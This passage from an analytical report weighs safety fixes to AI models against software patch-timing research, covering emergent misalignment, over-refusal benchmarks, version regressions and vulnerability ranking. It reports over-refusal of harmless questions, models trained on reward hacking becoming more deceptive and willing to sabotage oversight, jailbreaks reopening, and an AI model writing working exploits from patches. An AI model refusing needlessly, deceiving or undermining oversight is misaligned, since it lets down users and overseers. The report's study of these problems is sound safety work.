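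Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found no clear relationship between model size and the effect, perhaps because the largest model had only 70 billion weights. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, but only 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two newest models tested.

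Newer models may therefore be harder to corrupt by accident, but Gemma's shift on deception alone was 0.425, and the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain why Qwen changed so little.

One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona the model has already learned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found a pattern they interpreted as a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the models trained on bad advice behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual patterns in open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

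In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a group of persona-related patterns throughout training. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being taught. Blocking these patterns therefore did not separate the intended change from its side effect, at least in that model. Other researchers put more weight on the intentions implied by the training data or on the training process itself, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question open.

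A developer fixing a flaw normally trains the model on good answers, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found no misalignment after training on correct advice, so these experiments don't show that an ordinary safety fix will corrupt a model. The danger is a fix that uses bad examples or a faulty grader. The same researchers also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, as did the model in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

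Good behaviour can spread as well. After the insecure-code training, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment spread in open models, they could have avoided it by stopping training once the model had learned at least 90% of the task. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that when the training data was harmless, safety was usually worst early in training, so a developer can't rely on one stopping rule and has to test the model at several stages.

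### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful prompts with how often they refused harmless questions that seemed borderline. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless questions, with a rank correlation of 0.836, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered 78–84% of the harmless questions. Needless refusals were most common on hate and discrimination, at 16.3%, compared with 3.3% on illegal activities.

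Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the questions were chosen to be difficult. A comparison between models also can't show that any particular fix caused the refusals.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study, used a better design for that purpose. OpenAI trained one version of a model to refuse and another to give a safe answer where it could, and kept everything else the same. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways, and saw broadly similar patterns. Other developers could use matched versions to measure how much worse a safety fix makes a model for ordinary users.

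Outsiders mostly have to trust developers' figures on false refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biological research prompts. It notes that developers now compete to advertise fewer false refusals, but that for scientific work these claims rest on "no shared evidence base". The clearest public case of a fix causing false refusals is still Fable 5's retrained classifier.

### Regressions between released versions

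In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at some tasks, including recognising prime numbers and writing code that ran without editing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that the study mistook changes in behaviour for a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure. The original prime test used only prime numbers, so a model that had switched its usual guess from "yes" to "no" seemed to have lost a skill.

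Xu and Wu (2026) ran a more careful study, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. This rule produced almost no false alarms when they shuffled the version labels.

GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it was reliably worse on 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks. Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 4.4%, 15.0% and 13.3% respectively.

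Sol's average score on instruction following fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Its ability to follow instructions was mostly intact, but the format changes would still break the product of a customer whose software expects an exact format.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed. The tests show that updates to deployed models regularly break things that used to work. They don't show how often an update reopens a jailbreak, because they covered knowledge and skills, not safeguards.

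### Two fixes in the same model

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether two safety fixes interfere with each other. Each patch was a short sequence of learned values placed before every prompt, and left the model's weights unchanged. They made one patch to reduce toxic language in Llama-2 7B, then tried several ways of adding a fix for gender bias.

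| Version of the model | Toxic rate | Gender-bias score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 0.70 |
| Toxicity patch trained further on bias | 58% | 0.03 |
| Separate bias patch added to the toxicity patch | 83% | 0.15 |
| Average of two separate patches | 100% | 0.60 |

The toxic rate without a patch is high because the researchers chose prompts to provoke toxic answers. Every way of adding the bias fix undid at least part of the toxicity fix, and averaging the two patches undid all of it. In the two versions with further training, half the examples in the second round came from the toxicity data, to help preserve the earlier fix. For the patch trained further on bias, the toxic rate was 58% with or without these examples.

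The bias patch alone seemed to remove toxicity completely, but Arif and colleagues don't count this as a success because the quality of the text had collapsed. A developer that looked only at the safety score would have wrongly concluded that the patch worked.

Llama-2 is an old, small model, and a large developer would have better ways to combine its training data. Still, the experiment shows that two fixes can pass their tests separately but fail when combined. The closest public case in a deployed model is probably the GPT-4o update, whose separate changes seemed harmless until OpenAI combined them.

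### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A developer in a hurry can change a classifier or system prompt instead of the model's weights. For classifiers, this largely avoids side effects on the model's other behavior, because a classifier decides only what gets through. A new classifier might block too much or too little, but it can't make the model worse at mathematics or more inclined to flatter.

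This also makes a new classifier easier to check. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same sample of past requests and examine every case where their outputs differ. But retraining changes the classifier's own weights, so the new version may miss an attack that the old one caught, and the developer still has to rerun the old attacks.

The reply is weaker for system prompts because the model reads the system prompt in every conversation, so a new sentence can affect any answer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) lists system-prompt changes as a possible cause of regressions like those from a new model version, but it did not test them. Arif and colleagues' patches, which worked much like system prompts, interfered with each other even though the weights did not change.

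Another way to avoid retraining is activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs to make refusal more likely. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of this on four small open models. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had actually answered. For each request, they created 19 reworded versions and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or vocabulary.

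On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called CAST raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%. But the share of harmless prompts on nearby subjects that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.07 percentage points. A developer that relied on MMLU would have seen almost no side effects, while users with legitimate questions on those subjects would have been refused more often.

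The damage varied a lot. On Mistral 7B, CAST lowered the score on the harmless neighbours by only 7.8 points, but it also refused fewer harmful prompts (67.5%). Another method, AdaSteer, lowered the same model's score on the harmless neighbours by just 3.2 points but its MMLU score by almost 12. The two tests detect different kinds of damage, so a developer needs both.

### Which side effects have reached deployed models

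| Side effect | Deployed models | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| General update undoes a safety fix | Likely in GPT-4o's flattery; possible in the Inception jailbreak | Qi and colleagues: harmless training weakened refusals |
| Safety fix damages ordinary use | Fable 5's classifier flagged more harmless requests | Canesse and colleagues: steering blocked harmless neighbours |
| Two safety fixes interfere | No well-documented public case | Arif and colleagues: a bias fix partly undid a toxicity fix |

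Qi and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5 Turbo falls somewhere in between. They fine-tuned a real product through OpenAI's own service, but OpenAI had not made the update or released it to other users.

The lack of public cases of interference is weak evidence that interference doesn't happen, because an outsider who noticed an old jailbreak working again could not tell which later change caused it.

### What regression tests can catch

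Regression tests, which rerun saved prompts on each new version, work best on known faults with a clear right answer, such as a reported jailbreak that the model should refuse.

Developers need to run each prompt many times because a model's answers vary. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the items that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. Rare failures take even more attempts to detect. If a jailbreak works on 1% of attempts, a developer has about a 40% chance of seeing it in 50 attempts and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance.

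Developers could also test every fix as PatchBench does, on reworded versions of the jailbreak and on related harmless prompts. A language model wrote both kinds of prompt for PatchBench, so producing a set for each jailbreak report would take little effort.

But a developer can't save a prompt for a behaviour it has never thought about. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3 still met a range of requirements after updates. Large regressions were almost twice as common when the prompt did not state the requirement. One GPT-4o update made answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Customers may not notice that they depend on such behaviour until it disappears.

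Standard safety tests have similar gaps. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero for emergent misalignment on the usual eight questions but showed more discrimination on a broader test. They also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when something in the context triggers it.

Developers also have no reliable way to predict where an update will cause new problems. *No Universal Signal* examined several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answers, and found that the best one depended on the task and the update. A developer that has saved a jailbreak and retested it many times can therefore be fairly sure that an update hasn't reopened it, but much less sure that the update hasn't caused problems elsewhere.

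### Customers on old versions

A customer who stays on an old version avoids new regressions but keeps the old faults. The developer can't just send that customer the fix, because fine-tuning produces changes to one specific set of weights. The developer would have to repeat the training and testing on each old version, and each repaired version could have its own regressions. Linux distributors face similar work when they adapt a fix to an old kernel, but they can read the code they are changing.

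Customers can also stay on an old model only temporarily, because developers retire old models on published schedules. Skipping a version doesn't necessarily make the eventual move harder. In Xu and Wu's tests, a customer who went straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol would have seen reliably worse results on 5.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 15.0% for one who moved from GPT-5.5. On instruction following, the figure was 13.3% for both. But the customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have missed its better mathematics scores and any safety fixes it contained.

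Customers have to test with their own prompts, since general figures may not apply to them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of moving a system for judging search results from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5. The move made 4.8% of the judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5% worse with another. Stating requirements in the prompt should also help, since unstated ones often fail.

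Developers could make these moves safer by keeping the old and new versions available together long enough to compare them, and by listing safety fixes separately in the release notes. Customers could then see which known dangers they were accepting by waiting, although the list would leave out any general fix not yet recognised as important for safety.

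## Patch-timing models and where the comparison fails

Side effects give administrators a reason to wait before installing a fix, because other people may find its faults first. Beattie and colleagues modeled this idea mathematically in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). They suggested waiting 10 or 30 days, which is hard to reconcile with the later advice to install every kernel fix promptly.

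### The case for waiting

After a vendor releases a patch, two risks move in opposite directions. The risk that the patch is bad falls as early users try it without trouble. The risk of an attack rises, at least at first, as more attackers learn of the flaw and get tools to exploit it. For any given day, Beattie and colleagues compare two expected costs:

cost of patching = chance the patch is bad × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing it

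cost of not patching = chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from a break-in

The administrator should install the patch on the first day when patching costs no more than not patching. If installation costs almost nothing, and recovering from a break-in costs C times as much as recovering from a bad patch, the rule becomes

chance the patch is bad ≤ C × chance of a break-in.

To estimate the left-hand side, the researchers examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches (18%). Half of the 20 faults were found within 18 days, but one took 500 days to find.

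Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in costs five times as much as a bad patch. On the day of release, the chance of a bad patch is 18%, so the administrator should install it immediately if the chance of a break-in is at least 3.6%. By day 18, about 10% of the patches that still look good are bad, so the threshold falls to 2%.

The 10 and 30 days are bends in the curve of faulty patches, after which further waiting reveals fewer faults, rather than solutions to this equation. Beattie and colleagues couldn't calculate when the two risks are equal because they had no usable data on the chance of a break-in, which differs from site to site. The bends are also based on only 20 faulty patches, and the researchers acknowledged that they needed more data to be sure the bends were real. The rule of patching when the two risks are equal is itself only approximate, because total risk is lowest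 when one more day of waiting would add as much break-in risk as it removes bad-patch risk, and that may not be the day when the two are equal.

The break-in risk now rises much sooner than it did in 2002. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 published security patches for Firefox. It wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Firefox's public code. The model also wrote eight exploits from 21 Windows patches without seeing the source code, for about $2,000 each. An attacker still has to find targets and avoid detection, but a routine wait of 10 or 30 days is hard to justify for a machine that anyone on the internet can reach.

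Better data on attacks supports updating quickly, but not installing every update. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) compiled 350 hacking campaigns by 86 skilled groups between 2008 and 2020, and worked out how companies with different update policies would have fared. They covered five products for Windows, including Office and Flash Player. The odds of a break-in would have been 4.9 times as high for a company that waited a month to install each update as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months.

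Most companies, however, have to test updates before installing them, and with that delay the choice of updates mattered little. A company that updated only to fix publicly known vulnerabilities made 12% of the possible updates, and its odds of a break-in were not significantly different from those of a company that installed every update after the same delay. That doesn't prove the two policies are equally safe. But the researchers did allow for attacks on flaws that had an update but no CVE entry yet, as in the Debian break-in, and such attacks evidently didn't change the result much.

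This is the best evidence against Arnold and colleagues' advice, but it includes only publicly reported campaigns, so it may miss attackers who quietly use an unrecognised flaw. The five products were also desktop programs, whereas kernel developers publish each fix separately for anyone to read.

### Ranking by likely exploitation

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites estimates that attackers have been seen exploiting about 5% of known vulnerabilities, and that companies fix about 16% of their open vulnerabilities each month. Companies would therefore have enough capacity to fix the exploited 5% if they could identify them.

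The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is an attempt to do that. Each day a machine-learning model estimates the probability that attackers will be seen exploiting a given CVE in the next 30 days. The model learns from attacks that security companies detect on their customers' networks. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which builds the model, compares EPSS with a policy of fixing every vulnerability that CVSS scores 7 or higher. The CVSS policy covered 74.6% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the following month, but required fixing 50.7% of all vulnerabilities. EPSS gave about the same coverage and required fixing only 6%.

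EPSS version 5, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the model's score on the firm's own ranking test rose from 0.514 to 0.633. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

Version 4 did less well in an independent test. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores of 38,368 vulnerabilities from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication, then used each system to select 5% of them. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the vulnerabilities entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random selection would have included two on average. Twenty-one of the 40 were in neither system's selection.

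CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws tied at 9.8 that publication dates decided 1,678 of its 1,919 picks. With the luckiest tie-breaking, it would have caught nine. On flaws from early 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS caught three, too few to show which was better. The test was harder than the builder's test because it left out flaws that were already in the catalogue by day 30.

Mell and Spring advise against using EPSS alone. Its designers left past exploitation out of the model's inputs, so it underestimates the danger of flaws that attackers have already used. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) calls delay "the primary risk" but still recommends that security teams rank fixes, starting with everything in the KEV catalogue and then everything above a chosen EPSS score.

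Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists the usual ones: whether attackers are using the flaw or could copy a published demonstration, how much control the flaw gives them, whether they can reach the system, and how much the organisation or public safety depends on it. The answers lead to an action, which is "track", "attend" or "act" in the version that Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes.

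CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which replaced CVSS-based deadlines for US civilian federal agencies in June 2026, follows similar reasoning. It tells agencies to concentrate on the highest risks "rather than treating all vulnerabilities and systems equally". An agency asks whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give them partial or total control. According to the software company Automox, the answers set a deadline of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled major upgrade. The upgrade option has no fixed limit, so it permits the kind of open-ended deferral that left Fedora 7's users exposed.

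None of these methods deals with hidden impact. EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE number, and the bugs that worried Arnold and colleagues had none. Predictions can also fail when attackers' abilities change. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Triggering a flaw is only a step towards exploiting it, but the model also gained full control through one flaw rated "unlikely".

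AI developers have no public equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks. They could build one for hosted models, because they can search their own logs for each known technique. But the logs would show only past attempts, which are little help in predicting the use of a jailbreak that only one researcher knows.

### A worked example

How often low ratings have to be wrong before ranking does more harm than good depends on how long the low-rated fixes wait. In this invented example, a developer has 100 faults to fix. It rates 10 as severe and 90 as low, but a share p of the 90 is really severe. If it ranks the faults, it fixes the first 10 in 5 days and the rest in 60. If it treats them all alike, each takes 20 days. The number of days that severe flaws stay open is then

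with ranking: 10 × 5 + 90p × 60 = 50 + 5,400p

without ranking: 10 × 20 + 90p × 20 = 200 + 1,800p.

The totals are equal when p is about 4.2%. Above that, ranking leaves severe flaws open for longer overall.

Hurrying the 90 low-rated fixes also leaves less time to test them. If 1% of them each create a new severe flaw that lasts 20 days, treating all faults alike adds 18 severe-flaw-days, and the threshold rises to about 4.7%. If 10% do, it rises to about 9.2%. The threshold is much more sensitive to the wait for low-rated fixes:

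| Wait for low-rated fixes | Ranking loses if p exceeds | With 1% of hurried fixes creating a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| 60 days | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| 120 days | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 180 days | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the rough kernel rate of 1.4%, ranking would be better with a wait of 120 days but worse with one of 180. At the 15.6% that Zou and colleagues found among low-rated syzbot reports, it would be only slightly better even with a wait of 30 days. Nobody knows p for AI models because no developer has published the records needed to calculate it.

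The example also favors the policy of treating all faults alike. It assumes that the average fix takes 20 days under that policy and 54.5 days under ranking, so the developer must be able to work much faster when it stops ranking. If the average were 54.5 days either way, ranking would be better for any p below 100%. The case against ranking therefore depends on why the low-rated fixes are waiting. A vendor that holds finished fixes for the next scheduled release can ship them sooner with little extra effort, but a developer whose engineers are already busy can speed up low-rated fixes only by delaying severe ones.

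### Assumptions behind the kernel result

Arnold and colleagues' argument relies on several facts about Linux, most of which don't carry over to AI models:

| Assumption | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A fix already exists | Seldom | Only once the developer publishes a corrected version |
| Publishing the fix guides attackers | No | Barely |
| Users decide when to install it | No, except customers on older versions | Yes |
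| Fixes are separable | Partly, for classifiers | Mostly no |
| Severity stays constant | No | No |

In the kernel cases, programmers had already written the fix, and deferral saved only the work of adapting, testing and installing it. A jailbreak report usually arrives without a fix, so the severity rating decides when engineers start work, not when they ship a fix. Most of the exposure can therefore come before the point where Beattie and colleagues start measuring. The eventual fix is also less complete than a kernel patch. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. For a hosted model, how soon the developer puts some protection in place, such as a stricter classifier threshold, is thus a more useful measure than the age of an unshipped patch. The main exception is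 a fault that a rollback would fix, because the earlier version is already finished. With open weights, once a corrected version is released, careful users are in roughly the position of Linux administrators.

Attackers can't study a deferred fix to a hosted model the way they can study a published kernel patch, because changing the model publishes no code. But they may not need code, since a jailbreak is often just text that anyone can copy. The risk depends instead on when the technique becomes public and whether it works on other models. The CERT/CC note on the Inception jailbreak listed six companies' services, so a developer that fixed its own model and let the researcher publish could have exposed the other five. Techniques don't always transfer, though, and when FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models, it found universal jailbreaks for only two.

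A hosted fix might still leak some information. While a developer keeps the old and new versions available, an attacker could send the same prompts to both and look for answers that changed. This would be slower than reading a patch, but it could reveal how to attack customers who stayed on the old version. Anyone can compare two sets of open weights directly, but the differences are spread over billions of numbers and don't reveal a faulty line of code. An attacker has little reason to make the comparison, since fine-tuning away the safety training is easier.

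Who decides when to install a fix affects incentives as well as speed. Beattie and colleagues' administrator suffers the harm from both a bad patch and a break-in, so has good reason to balance the two risks. The developer of a hosted model decides for nearly everyone. If it blocks too many harmless requests, it loses customers, but if someone uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the harm from misuse. Under the 2002 rule, the chance of misuse would have to be ten times as high for a fix to seem worthwhile to the developer as it would if the developer bore all the harm. Liability, regulation or bad publicity can narrow that gap, as the government's intervention over Fable 5 did. Users of open-weight models choose when to install a fix, but that choice protects the public only if the user is not the attacker.

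Central control also changes what waiting achieves. In the 2002 model, a patch becomes safer to install as other people try it, and Beattie and colleagues joked that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. When a developer defers a fix to a hosted model, nobody outside the company is running that fix, so it gets no safer with time. The developer has to test it or release it to a small share of users first. Even these checks can mislead, since the users who tried GPT-4o's flattering update before launch seemed to like it.

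When fixes are separate, users can install the urgent ones and skip the rest. Ordinary software vendors already make this harder by combining security fixes with new features, as Di Tizio and colleagues point out, but the company in their study that made only 12% of updates could still skip the others. An AI developer can often update a classifier separately too, but fine-tuned corrections come only as part of a whole new model version, so none can arrive before the next release. People who have fine-tuned their own copy of an open-weight model generally also have to repeat that work on the corrected version.

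Constant severity is a simplification even for ordinary software, because attackers' interest in a flaw changes even though the flaw may not. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of the vulnerabilities attackers eventually exploit are first attacked more than 139 days after publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published in December 2025 whose EPSS probability rose from 3.5% on day 7 to 63.8% on day 30, while the CVSS score they used for it fell from 9.9 to 8.8. The flaw entered the KEV catalogue in March 2026.

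With AI models, the harm a flaw allows can change too, for instance when a stronger model arrives or customers connect the model to new tools. Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can make the same kind of change without the developer knowing. EPSS recalculates every score daily to account for changing risk, and the nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to retest low-rated jailbreaks on each new model. In the worked example, the developer would then measure p again at every launch, since one upgrade could push it past the threshold while the 90 low-rated fixes were still waiting.
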